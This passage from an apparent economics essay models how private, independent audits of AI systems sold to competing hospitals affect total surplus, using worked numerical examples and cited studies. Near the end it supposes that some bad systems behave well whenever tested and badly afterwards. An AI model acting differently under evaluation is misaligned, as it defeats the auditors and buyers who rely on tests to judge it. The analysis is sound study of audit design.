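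A demanding auditor might pass 40% of good systems and 2% of bad ones. No pass is conclusive, so surplus must eventually fall to zero in the high-cost case as more hospitals enter. But a pass has a likelihood ratio of 20, while a fail, which most good systems also get, has a ratio of only about 0.61, so it takes many refusals to outweigh one pass. Surplus therefore rises from 0.074 with one hospital to 0.156 with six, then declines, reaching zero at 55. A study of markets with up to six buyers would correctly find that entry raises welfare in that range, but would miss the later decline.

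In both running cases, a second hospital helps exactly when the average system is worth deploying, but only because a pass and a fail from the standard audit cancel out. This rule doesn't hold for the demanding auditor in this example. At a cost of 0.6, the average system isn't worth deploying, but five more hospitals after the first still help.

Surplus can also fall at first when the theorem predicts an eventual rise. Suppose the standard auditor starts to issue two kinds of pass. She rates 20% of good systems "excellent" and never gives that rating to a bad one. A further 60% of good systems and 20% of bad ones get "satisfactory", and the rest fail. Under the theorem, surplus in the high-cost case should now eventually rise to the full-information level of 0.200. But with one to three hospitals, each buys after either rating, and surplus falls as before, from 0.100 to 0.084 to 0.052. With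 four, hospitals begin to refuse some of the satisfactory systems, and surplus recovers to 0.066. They don't insist on "excellent" every time until there are nine of them, when surplus is 0.173.

For a vendor who can realistically approach three or four hospitals, the test for the newest hospital is a better guide than the theorem. It uses the same inputs (the prior, the cost and the two pass rates) and gives a result for each number of buyers.

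### Would too many hospitals enter?

Nobody chooses the number of buyers to maximize total surplus. In the low-cost case, a third hospital expects to gain 0.104 by joining the market, a third of the total surplus, so it has good reason to start auditing. But its entry lowers total surplus by 0.004, because the first two hospitals' expected gains fall from 0.158 to 0.104 each. When audits are free, a hospital never expects to lose by joining, regardless of how its entry affects the others.

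Audit fees limit this somewhat. Suppose that in the high-cost case a hospital pays 0.02 for an audit each time a vendor calls, or $200,000 if a good deployment is worth $10 million. When three hospitals already audit what they are offered, a fourth expects to gain only about 0.011 per call before the fee, so it stays out. Three hospitals can each cover the fee, but one would be best, because a second lowers total surplus even before counting the cost of its audits.

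In the low-cost case, the same fee deters no hospital. However many rivals a hospital has, it expects to gain at least 0.08 from auditing a system that reaches it, because a system that passes always has at least a 50% chance of being good and deployment costs only 0.25. Cavounidis proves that a minimum cost per test always caps the number of appraisers who can profit, provided testing is worthwhile for a lone appraiser. That proof doesn't apply here because it requires that appraisers can keep testing for as long as they like. If hospitals could do that, one that had seen a single pass and put the chance of a good system at only 50% might well pay for another audit before buying. If every hospital did so, each refusal would be stronger evidence to the next hospital that the system is bad.

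## Does it help if each buyer hires a second auditor, or a sharper one?

With the number of hospitals fixed, each can still learn more before deciding, from a second report or a more accurate auditor. The extra information cannot hurt a lone hospital if audits are free, but it can hurt two hospitals, depending on whether it mainly leads them to refuse systems they would have bought or to buy systems they would have refused.

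### Two reports before each decision

Suppose Eastside and Westside each hire two auditors from the standard example, and all four make their mistakes independently. At either hospital, a good system passes both audits 64% of the time, passes one and fails one 32% of the time, and fails both 4% of the time. For a bad system, the figures are 4%, 32% and 64%. Two passes have a likelihood ratio of 16, and two fails have a ratio of 1/16. A split result has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the hospital's belief.

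In the high-cost case, a split result is never enough to buy, because an offer cannot raise a hospital's belief above the prior of 50% and the hospital needs 60%. Each hospital therefore buys only after two passes, so it refuses 36% of good systems and 96% of bad ones. By the formula for an offer, the odds that an offered system is good are 1.36/1.96, a belief of 41%. Two passes raise that belief to 92%, so the hospital buys, and this rule is an equilibrium. Total surplus is 0.2 × (1 − 0.36²) − 0.3 × (1 − 0.96²) = 0.151, up from 0.084 with one auditor each.

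In the low-cost case, a hospital needs only one pass out of two to accept a system. If both hospitals refuse only after two fails, each refuses 4% of good systems and 64% of bad ones. The odds that a system is good, given that it is offered, are then 1.04/1.64, which is a probability of 39%. A split result leaves this at 39%, above the 25% the hospital needs, while two fails lower it to 4%. This rule is therefore an equilibrium too, but total surplus is 0.375 × (1 − 0.04²) − 0.125 × (1 − 0.64²) = 0.301, down from 0.315. Neither case has any other equilibrium.

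| Two hospitals | Low cost, one auditor each | Low cost, two auditors each | High cost, one auditor each | High cost, two auditors each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital buys after | a pass | at least one pass | a pass | two passes |
| Good systems deployed | 96% | 99.8% | 96% | 87.0% |
| Bad systems deployed | 36% | 59.0% | 36% | 7.8% |
| Total surplus | 0.315 | 0.301 | 0.084 | 0.151 |
| Surplus if there were only one hospital | 0.275 | 0.315 | 0.100 | 0.116 |

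Out of 100 good systems and 100 bad ones, the second auditors stop 9 good deployments and 28 bad ones in the high-cost case, which is a clear gain. In the low-cost case, they can change the outcome only for the 4 good and 64 bad systems that failed their first audit at both hospitals. Hospitals now buy about 4 of these good systems and 23 of the bad ones because they pass a second audit. Only one in seven of these extra purchases is good, and at a cost of 0.25 the hospitals need one in four to be good.

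The low-cost figures are the same as those for four hospitals with one auditor each, because in both markets the vendor makes a sale if any one of four auditors passes his system. Hiring second auditors therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of hospitals. Four low-cost hospitals with two auditors each would have a surplus of 0.271, less than that of a single hospital with one auditor.

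The two low-cost hospitals would do slightly better, at 0.317, if both insisted on two passes, but neither would stick to that policy. If Westside insisted on two passes, a system with a split result at Eastside would have a 41% chance of being good, and Eastside would want to buy it.

In the high-cost case, second auditors restore much of the surplus lost to entry. With five hospitals, surplus rises from zero to 0.143 when each hires a second auditor. Surplus peaks at three hospitals instead of one. Passing two audits is still not conclusive, so Akkar's theorem on large markets applies, and surplus reaches zero with 27 hospitals.

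### A third and a fourth auditor

The effect changes direction with each further auditor.

| Auditors per hospital | Two hospitals, low cost | Two hospitals, high cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.315 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.301 | 0.151 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.139 |
| 4 | 0.334 | 0.177 |

With one or three auditors, both low-cost and high-cost hospitals buy when most reports are passes. With two or four, the reports can tie, in which case low-cost hospitals buy and high-cost hospitals refuse. Adding a second or fourth auditor therefore makes low-cost hospitals more willing to buy and high-cost hospitals less willing. The next auditor breaks the ties and has the opposite effect.

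A lone hospital gains from every one of these additions. With enough independent reports, two hospitals also come close to the perfect-information levels of 0.375 and 0.200, because each can tell good systems from bad on its own evidence, regardless of what others may have refused. The losses come from adding one or two auditors, the kind of increase a hospital could realistically afford.

### Positive and negative overrides

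Akkar classifies extra information by what the buyer would have done without it. Suppose a follow-up test splits an audit finding into a better one and a worse one. If the buyer would have bought after the original finding, the test is a negative override, since it can only turn a purchase into a refusal. If she would have refused, it is a positive override, which can only do the reverse. The terms come from credit scoring, where a loan officer can revise a computer's score down or up and bank supervisors already treat the two kinds of revision differently.

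A second auditor checks the system whether the first passed or failed it. In the high-cost case, the second finding changes the buyer's decision only when it is a fail after a pass, which cancels a purchase. In the low-cost case, it does so only when it is a pass after a fail, which leads to a purchase.

However, the effect on the decision is what counts, and a second report that follows a fail can be a negative override, meaning that it cancels a purchase. If deployment costs only 0.1, two hospitals with one auditor each buy every system, because even one that fails its audit has a 20% chance of being good. With two auditors each, they refuse systems that fail both audits, and surplus rises from 0.400 to 0.420.

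Akkar's Theorem 3 covers audits with any finite number of possible findings, in both the most selective and the least selective equilibrium. Under the theorem, a negative override never lowers total surplus. A positive override never raises it, unless the buyer should buy after the new, better finding even if every other buyer had refused.

Negative overrides help for the same reason that more selective equilibria do. They affect only systems that some buyer would have bought and that every buyer now refuses. Such a system is even less likely to be good than any buyer thinks, so leaving it undeployed saves money on average.

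The follow-up also shifts buyers' beliefs, because it makes refusals more common. Akkar accounts for this by noting that buyers could ignore the follow-up and reproduce the old outcome exactly. He proves that the new equilibrium is at least as selective as the old outcome, and that no less selective rule of the same kind can yield more surplus than an equilibrium.

Positive overrides affect the systems that every buyer would have refused and that one now buys. If the follow-up rarely reverses a refusal, then almost all of these systems have a reversal at one buyer and refusals at the other n − 1. Buying them is worthwhile only if

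$$\text{prior odds}\times\left(\frac{r_H}{r_L}\right)^{n-1}\times\text{likelihood ratio of the new finding}\;\ge\;\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where r_H and r_L are the chances that a buyer refused a good and a bad system before the follow-up existed. When this holds, Akkar calls adverse selection irrelevant, because a buyer who learned that everyone else had refused would still want to buy. Apart from the treatment of ties, the inequality is the test for whether the newest hospital raises surplus, with the new finding in place of a pass. Entry and positive overrides have the same effect, which is to give systems that everyone has refused another chance.

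For the two low-cost hospitals, the new finding is a fail followed by a pass, with a likelihood ratio of 1. The left side is 1 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 and the right side is 1/3, so the condition isn't met and surplus falls. If Eastside knew that Westside had refused such a system after a single fail, it would put the chance that the system is good at 20% and refuse too. Since it doesn't know, it puts the chance at 40% and buys.

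Surplus can fall even when the condition is met. At a cost of 0.17, the right side is only 0.205, so a few positive overrides would raise surplus. Surplus rises from 0.368 to 0.370 if only one of the two hospitals hires a second auditor, but falls to 0.364 if both do, because the second hospital's extra purchases come from systems that have already failed three audits.

The theorem also doesn't cover changes that affect decisions through both kinds of override. Any Blackwell improvement breaks down into a finite series of such splits, as Akkar notes, but some may raise surplus while others lower it. An analyst also has to know what buyers would have done at each stage, which is easy to work out in the standard example but may be hard to observe in a real market.

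### A sharper pass or a sharper fail

Akkar has a simpler result for audits that return only a pass or a fail. An auditor can improve by making her passes stronger evidence that a system is good, or her fails stronger evidence that it is bad. By Theorem 2, strengthening passes alone never lowers total surplus, while strengthening fails alone may raise it at first but eventually lowers it.

| Auditor | Good systems passed | Bad systems passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a fail | One hospital, high cost | Two hospitals, high cost |
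|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 20% | 4 | 1/4 | 0.100 | 0.084 |
| Sharper pass | 77.1% | 8.6% | 9 | 1/4 | 0.129 | 0.140 |
| Sharper fail | 91.4% | 22.9% | 4 | 1/9 | 0.114 | 0.077 |
| Sharper in both | 90% | 10% | 9 | 1/9 | 0.150 | 0.141 |

The auditor with the sharper pass fails slightly more good systems (22.9% instead of 20%) but passes far fewer bad ones (8.6% instead of 20%). The auditor with the sharper fail passes 22.9% of bad systems and fails 8.6% of good ones. Either auditor would be an improvement for a lone hospital, but the sharper fail lowers surplus when there are two high-cost hospitals.

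The proof treats each improvement as a follow-up test. A sharper pass is equivalent to rechecking every system that passes and overturning 57% of the passes given to bad systems and under 4% of those given to good ones. This recheck is a negative override, so it raises surplus by the argument already given.

Making an auditor's fail verdicts more accurate is equivalent to adding an appeals process that rescues 57% of the good systems the auditor wrongly failed and lets through fewer than 4% of the bad ones. Even such an accurate process can do harm, because a market with two hospitals already has an appeals process. A system that fails at Eastside can go to Westside, whose auditor passes 80% of the good systems that Eastside's auditor wrongly failed, so most of those that the added appeal rescues would have found a buyer anyway.

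The appeal can change the outcome only for systems that fail at both hospitals. Out of 100 good and 100 bad systems, 4 good ones and 64 bad ones fail at both. The appeal reverses the outcome for about 3.3 of those good systems and 4.5 of the bad ones. Only 42% of the systems that pass on appeal are therefore good, which is too few at a cost of 0.6.

For pass-or-fail audits in which buyers refuse after a fail, the ratio r_H/r_L in the condition is the likelihood ratio of a fail. In the high-cost case with two hospitals, making a fail stronger evidence of a bad system lowers surplus once that ratio is below 0.375. The standard auditor's ratio is 0.25, so her fails are already slightly too strong. Surplus would peak at 0.086 with an auditor who passed only 69% of good systems and 17% of bad ones.

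Each extra hospital makes a sharper fail less likely to help. In the low-cost case with two hospitals, the turning point is a ratio of 1/12, and the sharper fail in the table raises surplus from 0.315 to 0.322. With three hospitals, the turning point is 0.29. The standard auditor is already beyond it, so the same improvement lowers surplus from 0.311 to 0.307.

If the average system is worth deploying, a fail must also be strong enough evidence for hospitals to act on. In the low-cost case, two hospitals can settle into buying every system as long as a fail has a ratio of at least 1/3, which leaves surplus at 0.250. Just below that ratio, they have to start refusing failed systems, and surplus jumps to 0.306. Stronger warnings can therefore help a great deal where hospitals would otherwise ignore them.

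### Choosing the pass mark

What makes an auditor sharper depends on what she is testing for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying their size, the amount of data they received, and how far they could see into the model under test. One task was to tell whether a large language model's reply was a lie. The auditors averaged an AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 example replies but no view of the model's internal layers, 0.92 with 100 examples and a view of one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and a view of that layer.

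Another task was to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Networks given only the model's final predictions did no better than chance, however much data they had. In the lie-detection task, networks with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds. Beyond a certain point, extra training data slightly lowered the score on those other kinds.

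A higher AUC means that a test separates good from bad more cleanly, but which errors become rarer depends on where the auditor sets the pass mark. The auditor with the sharper pass and the one with the sharper fail could be using the same test, the first with a strict pass mark and the second with a lenient one. In the high-cost case, the strict mark is better with one hospital (0.129 against 0.114) and much better with two (0.140 against 0.077).

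In the low-cost case, a lone hospital does better with the lenient mark (0.314 against 0.279), because wrongly refusing a good system does it three times as much harm as wrongly buying a bad one. Two hospitals together do better with the strict mark (0.335 against 0.322), but each would choose the lenient mark for itself, whichever mark the other used.

### What a second audit has to earn

All these figures exclude the cost of the audits and leave open who pays for them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), philanthropy and the leading AI companies fund most AI assessment organisations today, and payments from business users are one of several possible alternatives. Suppose each hospital pays its own auditors the same fee as before, 0.02 per audit, and can order at most two audits of any system.

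A hospital can order its two audits one at a time. Cavounidis gives the example of an investor who interviews a start-up's founders and pays for market analysis only if she likes what she hears. In the high-cost case, a hospital should order a second audit only after a pass, because after a fail it would not buy, whatever the second result.

With one auditor per hospital, each high-cost system needs 1.5 audits on average, since the vendor sometimes visits both hospitals. Total surplus after fees is 0.054. If each hospital always orders two reports, each system needs 3.3 audits on average and surplus is 0.084. If each hospital orders a second report only if the first is a pass, the average falls to 2.4 audits and surplus rises to 0.103. Used this way, second audits would raise total surplus at any fee below 0.074. A hospital would pay about 0.07 for one, so its own interest roughly matches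 the two hospitals' joint interest.

In the low-cost case, the two interests conflict. A hospital would order a second audit only after a fail, hoping for a pass that justifies buying. When audits are free and each hospital has one auditor, each expects to gain 0.158. If Eastside alone adds a second auditor, its expected gain rises to 0.176 and Westside's falls to 0.136. Westside can recover part of that loss by adding one too, which leaves both with 0.150.

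A second audit after a fail is worth 0.043 to a hospital whose rival has one auditor and 0.039 to one whose rival has two. Both values exceed the fee of 0.02, so each hospital buys second audits whatever its rival does. When both do, total surplus after fees falls from 0.285 to 0.259.

A higher fee would discourage second audits, but it would also apply to first audits. At a fee of 0.045, no low-cost hospital would order a second audit. But the 1.5 first audits each system needs would cost 0.068, slightly more than the 0.065 they add to surplus, so the two hospitals would do slightly better to buy every system unaudited.

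## Does the argument hold for AI systems, which can be sold many times?

In Akkar's model, the vendor has one object and stops looking for buyers once it sells. A triage system is software, so a vendor who has licensed it to Eastside can also license it to Westside. If he calls on every hospital whatever the others decide, a hospital learns nothing from his call about whether others refused. Each hospital then starts from the prior of 50%, as a lone buyer does, and adverse selection disappears.

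If the system can be sold to every hospital, ten high-cost hospitals with one auditor each would have a total surplus of 1.000, ten times the lone hospital's 0.100. If they were competing for a single installation, total surplus would be zero. With separate installations, better audits can't hurt any of the hospitals, because each makes its decision alone, as in Blackwell's theorem. Private reports still waste information, since each hospital reads only one of the ten reports on the same software, but adding an eleventh hospital doesn't harm the other ten.

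*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the AI industry as one language model provider serving several competing firms at once. Each firm's profit rises when its rivals' costs rise, so a system that cuts one firm's costs also lowers its rivals' profits. When buyers compete for the same customers, adding up their separate gains therefore overstates the total, though the auditors do not cause this.

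### When a vendor's call is bad news again

A vendor can copy software without limit, but his engineers can connect it to only so many hospitals' records. Suppose he can manage only two installations, and he approaches high-cost hospitals in random order until he has sold both. He reaches a given hospital only if fewer than two of the hospitals before it have bought, which is more likely if the system is bad.

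| High-cost hospitals | Surplus, one installation | Surplus, two installations | Surplus, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.163 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.500 |

With two installations, a third hospital adds no surplus and a fourth reduces it. Surplus reaches zero with nine hospitals instead of five. The effect depends on the number of hospitals per installation the vendor can manage. A large vendor with spare engineers is close to the last column, while a start-up with one installation team is close to the first.

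Software sold under an exclusive licence is also like a single object, for instance when a hospital chain buys the sole right to use a system in its region. Bespoke systems are a less clear case. A hospital that commissions one has no earlier refusals to worry about, but another buyer does if the hospital rejects the finished system and the developer then offers it to them.

A vendor who can sell any number of installations still has to decide where to send his sales staff. If he calls on smaller hospitals only after the larger ones have said no, a smaller hospital can treat his call as evidence against the system. Often the hospital won't know whether a vendor calls on everyone or only after others have refused. Suppose there are two hospitals, and half of vendors call on both whatever happens, while the other half stop after one sale. A call then lowers a hospital's estimate of the probability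 that the system is good from 50% to 46%. If every vendor stopped after one sale, the estimate would fall to 40%.

Akkar's model also assumes that an object is worth the same to every buyer. This often fails for AI systems, since a triage system may suit Westside's patients but not Eastside's. Suppose a system's quality is the same at both hospitals half the time and independent between them the rest of the time. Even if the vendor can make only one sale, a call now lowers Eastside's belief only to 45%. In the high-cost case, the second hospital raises surplus from 0.100 to 0.117 instead of lowering it to 0.084, because many of the systems Westside refuses are good for Eastside. The second hospital lowers surplus only if quality is shared more than about three-quarters of the time.

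That is a serious limit on the argument. It matters most for systems whose performance depends on local records and working habits, and least for faults that would be present wherever the software is used, such as a security hole.

### How organisations buy AI, and whether they share what they learn

Evidence on actual purchases supports the assumption that findings stay private better than it supports the assumption that vendors move on because of refusals.

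The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, studied 13 AI purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from these purchases. In April 2025, the White House budget office had told agencies to share what they knew through an online repository built by the General Services Administration. Officials at all four agencies said they weren't prepared to do so because their own policies didn't require them to collect lessons. GAO concluded that agencies were therefore missing chances to reuse good contract terms, including terms on testing, and to avoid one another's mistakes.

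These agencies belong to one government and don't compete for customers. If they don't share what they learn, rival hospitals seem even less likely to. But the evidence is indirect, because a lesson from a purchase is broader than an audit report. The 13 purchases were also not a representative sample.

Private organisations describe much the same thing. Fathom, a group that campaigns for shared systems of AI assurance, interviewed people who deploy AI in healthcare, finance, property and payroll. According to Fathom's *The Missing Layer*, each organisation builds its own vetting process largely from scratch, and the work is not shared or recognised elsewhere. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, on an event it held in May 2026, adds that deployers have only a limited view of how vendors built and validated their systems. Fathom has a cause to promote and interviewed few people, but GAO, which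 had no such cause, found the same lack of sharing.

Outside audits are also far from universal. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, told Fathom that using external auditors for every application would be "unworkable", but that for high-risk decisions it becomes "almost a standard". The model therefore fits a triage system better than a tool for drafting letters. Expertise is also limited. Officials told GAO they had trouble getting data scientists and other specialists to evaluate vendors' proposals.

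Contracts could keep findings private, either through a confidentiality clause that binds the auditor or through a licence that forbids the customer to publish test results. The people Fathom interviewed mention neither, and attribute the lack of sharing to a lack of common standards. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says that she has to work out with every client what a good result would be. Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI adds that when each firm devises its own tests, their numbers are hard to compare. Removing every confidentiality clause would therefore not be enough to let one hospital use another's report.

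What a buyer can infer from a vendor's approach depends on how the purchase began. GAO distinguishes purchases that an agency started by seeking AI solutions from those in which a company introduced a product nobody had asked for. A vendor who answers a public request would probably have done so whether or not other buyers had turned them down, so a buyer can infer little about earlier refusals from the bid. An unsolicited pitch is closer to Akkar's model. The argument depends most on how often such pitches followed a refusal elsewhere, which GAO doesn't report.

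Some agencies also buy AI as a continuing service rather than a finished product. As Fathom points out, a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today. A refusal from two versions ago and the last auditor's pass are then both weak evidence about the current system.

### When the licence fee exceeds the vendor's cost

Akkar's main model fixes the price at the lowest the vendor will accept, but software vendors usually charge more than an extra copy costs them. In Tsoy's model, the provider bargains with each firm over a fee, which can be a charge per token (the unit of text that a language model processes) or a flat subscription on top of running costs. Only the charge per token makes firms use the language model less. The type of fee matters little for a hospital's yes-or-no decision, since either type adds to what the hospital pays.

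If a vendor has a single installation to sell, with a deployment cost of 0.25 and a licence fee of 0.35, a hospital pays 0.6 in all and behaves exactly as in the high-cost case. But the fee only moves money from the hospital to the vendor. Deployment still uses up 0.25 in resources, so total surplus follows the low-cost series.

| Hospitals | Hospitals' gains | Vendor's fees | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
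| 1 | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.231 | 0.315 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.278 | 0.301 |

The second hospital now raises total surplus, although it still lowers the hospitals' combined gains. Out of 100 good and 100 bad systems, it buys 16 good and 16 bad ones that the first hospital refused. At a price of 0.6, these purchases cost the hospitals 3.2 more than they bring in, but the vendor gains 11.2 from the 32 fees, so society gains 8. A hospital counts the fee as a loss, so it demands stronger evidence than is best for society. When buyers are too cautious, giving the vendor another chance to sell is more likely to raise total surplus.

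The fee also keeps surplus higher in a large market. At a price equal to cost, low-cost hospitals buy after every pass, and surplus falls towards 0.250 as their number grows. With the fee, they start to turn down some systems that pass, and surplus levels off at about 0.288 because they make fewer of the doubtful purchases that would reduce the value of the audits. A fee that raised the total price above 0.8 would stop even a lone hospital from buying after a pass, and surplus would be zero.

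A fee can also make better auditing harmful where repeat sales had made it safe. With one auditor and the same fee of 0.35, a lone hospital buys after a pass, as does one of many that a vendor calls on regardless. Total surplus is then 0.275. With two auditors, the hospital buys only after two passes, so it turns down 16 more good systems and 16 more bad ones out of 100 of each. Its gains rise from 0.100 to 0.116, as Blackwell's theorem implies, but the vendor's fees fall from 0.175 to 0.119, and total surplus drops to 0.235.

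The second auditor here is a negative override, the kind of extra information that never lowers surplus under Akkar's Theorem 3. The theorem doesn't apply because the amount a hospital saves by refusing a system is no longer the amount society saves. With two hospitals and one installation, the fee has the opposite effect. Second auditors raise total surplus slightly, from 0.315 to 0.317, whereas they lowered it to 0.301 when the price equaled cost.

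So we can't tell whether another auditor raises or lowers welfare from the number of hospitals and auditors alone. We also need to know the price. A researcher who measured only buyers' gains would get the wrong sign for the effect of adding a second hospital in the first example, and for the effect of adding a second auditor in the case with only one hospital.

### When bad systems harm outsiders

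Total surplus so far counts only what the hospital and the vendor gain or lose. A triage system that ranks patients badly also harms the patients. Suppose each bad deployment harms people outside the sale by a further 0.25, while hospitals decide as before. With one installation to sell, the low-cost series falls from 0.275, 0.315, 0.311 and 0.301 to 0.250, 0.270, 0.250 and 0.227.

Surplus still peaks at two hospitals, but the third now cancels everything the second added. If outsiders suffer harm of h, the right-hand side of the test for the newest hospital rises from c/(1 − c) to (c + h)/(1 − c). In the standard example, the left-hand side is 1 for the second hospital, so at a deployment cost of 0.25 that hospital raises surplus only if h is below 0.5. Benefits to outsiders from good systems would make an added hospital more likely to raise surplus.

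The effect is worse for high-cost hospitals. With the same outside harm, surplus is 0.075 with one hospital, 0.039 with two and slightly below zero with three. Without audits, these hospitals would buy nothing and nobody would be harmed, but audits give them enough confidence to deploy systems whose harms fall partly on others. Akkar's guarantee that private audits never do worse than no audits therefore holds for buyers but not for the public.

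Law can shift those costs. Fathom points out that when an AI system causes harm, customers sue the company that deployed it, not the one that built the model. In Tsoy's main model, the firms that use the AI likewise bear all the costs of safety failures. The provider in that model may then invest too little in safety, because it doesn't receive the full value of its improvements.

If a low-cost hospital had to pay for the outside harm of 0.25 itself, it would buy a system only if the chance that the system is good were at least 40%, instead of 25%. With one auditor per hospital, this liability changes only who bears the losses, because a system that passes always has at least a 50% chance of being good. With two auditors at each of two hospitals, liability also changes what the hospitals buy. A system with one pass and one fail has a 39% chance of being good if both hospitals buy such systems,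 and 41% if neither does. In equilibrium, each hospital buys half of them, and surplus after outside harm rises from 0.227 to 0.270. This is exactly the surplus with one auditor each, so liability removes the harm from adding the second auditors, but adding them still brings no benefit.

### When the vendor knows what he is selling

Vendors usually know more about their systems than buyers do. In Akkar's main analysis this makes no difference, because the vendor will accept the same price whatever the quality. In Akerlof's used-car market, by contrast, the owner of a good car wants more for it. Akerlof (2003), in *Writing the “The Market for ‘Lemons'*, traces the problem to a question horse traders ask: if he wants to sell that horse, do I really want to buy it? The seller's willingness to sell is a bad sign about the horse's quality, even if no other buyer has seen it.

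A software vendor keeps his copy after a sale, so he gives up less than someone who sells a horse. But a better system may still cost him more to supply, because it needs more computing power each time a hospital uses it or more staff to support it. He then needs a higher price for each copy of a good system, and Akerlof's problem arises however many copies he can make.

Suppose a good system is worth 1 to a hospital and costs the vendor 0.4 to run, while a bad one is worth 0 and costs nothing to run. Half of systems are good, and the hospital has no costs of its own. Without an audit, a system is worth 0.5 to the hospital on average, so the hospital can offer 0.4, and vendors of both kinds accept. Every good system is used, and the average surplus per system is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

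Now the standard auditor tests each system and everyone can see the result. Systems that pass still sell. A system that fails is worth only 0.2 to the hospital, which is less than the vendor of a good system will accept, so the 20% of good systems that fail go unused. Total surplus falls to 0.24. The hospital's own surplus still rises, from 0.10 to 0.20, if it pays 0.4 after a pass and nothing after a fail. Vendors of bad systems lose 0.16 because most of them can no longer sell a worthless system for 0.4.

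If running a good system costs 0.7 instead, the same audit raises surplus from zero to 0.12. Without the audit, the hospital will pay at most 0.5, so vendors of good systems don't sell. The hospital will pay up to 0.8 for a system that passes, so good systems that pass can be sold. Auditing therefore helps when good systems would not otherwise be sold, but it can lower surplus when they would.

Roberts (2015), in *The Effects of Buyer Information on Consumer and Total Welfare*, proves that extra information for buyers can lower total welfare even though every trade in the model is worthwhile and all buyers see the same signal. Welfare can fall because fewer goods are sold, as in the example with a running cost of 0.4. It can also fall when more goods are sold, because the information changes which goods sell. Roberts also studies a market in which a few buyers know quality perfectly. These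 experts take the better goods and leave worse ones for everyone else, which can reduce both consumers' gains and total welfare. This resembles Akkar's adverse selection, except that the uninformed buyers in Roberts's market have no signals of their own.

*Information and the Market for Lemons* (Levin, 2001) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about buyers, finding that making the seller's private information public always improves trade as long as demand falls as price rises. The two results are consistent because the buyers learn different things. As Roberts explains, Levin's buyers find out whether an item is above or below some level of quality, so no high-quality item is put in the lower group by mistake. With only two qualities, that would be a perfect audit, and surplus in the example would stay at 0.30. An audit that fails one good system in five does put some good systems in the lower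 group.

Levin finds that giving sellers better information can either raise or lower trade. It makes buyers warier of anything a seller is willing to sell, but it may also change what sellers offer. In the example with a running cost of 0.7, a vendor who didn't know his system's quality would expect to spend 0.35 on running it. He would sell at 0.5, and surplus would be 0.15. Once he knows the quality, trade in good systems stops and surplus is zero.

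*Lemonade from Lemons* (Kartik and Zhong, 2025) studies a seller who posts a price to one buyer, in a setting where trade never destroys value. It shows that changing only what each side knows can produce any division of the gains in which the buyer doesn't lose on average and the seller gets at least what he could guarantee himself. That guarantee is the larger of zero and the buyer's lowest possible value minus the seller's average cost. With a running cost of 0.4, it is zero, so total surplus can be anything from zero to 0.30 depending on who knows what, and either side can end up with all of it.

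Even though the seller sets the price, the buyer can get all the gains from trade if she takes any higher price as a sign of the worst quality and refuses to pay it. The full gains are also available when neither side knows anything and when both know everything. Losses occur between these extremes, where any real audit leaves a market. Kartik and Zhong add that, in the single-seller markets they study, the outcome best for the buyer also has the highest total surplus, but that this can fail once some trades destroy value, as deploying a bad triage system does.

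Private warnings to the seller can be especially harmful in such markets when they are rare. In *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026) identify broad conditions under which trade between one seller and one buyer always achieves at least a fixed share of the possible gains. That share depends on how often the seller receives his most pessimistic signal. In one of their examples, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller learns only whether it falls below a threshold. In one equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anyone willing to sell has received bad news. Sellers with better news can't get an acceptable price, so they withdraw, which confirms her assumption. If the threshold separates out the worst tenth of goods, this equilibrium achieves less than 1% of the possible gains. Other equilibria achieve much more, but the buyer and seller can't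 be sure of reaching one. A vendor's private test for a serious defect could have this effect on sales of an AI system, even if the test almost never finds one.

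## How conclusive and how independent are audits of AI systems?

The standard example takes an auditor's pass rates as given and assumes that auditors make mistakes independently, but real audits may fit neither assumption. Whether surplus eventually rises or falls as buyers enter a market depends on whether an audit can return a conclusive pass. Mistakes that all auditors share also affect the market differently from independent ones.

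### What a clean run of tests is worth

Suppose an auditor feeds a triage system 300 past cases and checks every answer. A good system never makes a dangerous error, and a bad one makes them in 1% of cases, so the probability that a bad system makes none in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A run with no dangerous errors therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 20, which raises a 50% belief that the system is good to 95%. The ratio passes 100 with 459 error-free cases and 1,000 with 688, but it stays finite however many cases the auditor checks.

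In this example, only bad systems make errors, so a single error proves that a system is bad. The first hospital a vendor visits therefore buys every good system, and later hospitals can only add purchases of bad ones. In the high-cost case, total surplus is 0.185 with one hospital, close to the 0.200 under perfect information. It falls to 0.133 with five hospitals and reaches zero with 22.

The ratio of 20 also depends on the 300 cases being a random sample of the patients the system will see. If the system makes errors only on children and the sample includes none, it will pass whether it is good or bad, and the ratio is 1.

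Now suppose that one in ten bad systems behaves well whenever it is tested and badly afterwards. This can happen without deceit, since the developer may have tuned the system on cases like the auditor's. A bad system now passes all 300 cases with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.049 = 0.144, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 7. More tests shrink only the second term, so the ratio can never exceed 10. In a market where one system in ten is good, even an unlimited number of passed tests would raise a lone buyer's belief that the system is good only to 53%, and a high-cost hospital should still refuse it.

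### Right once and right every time

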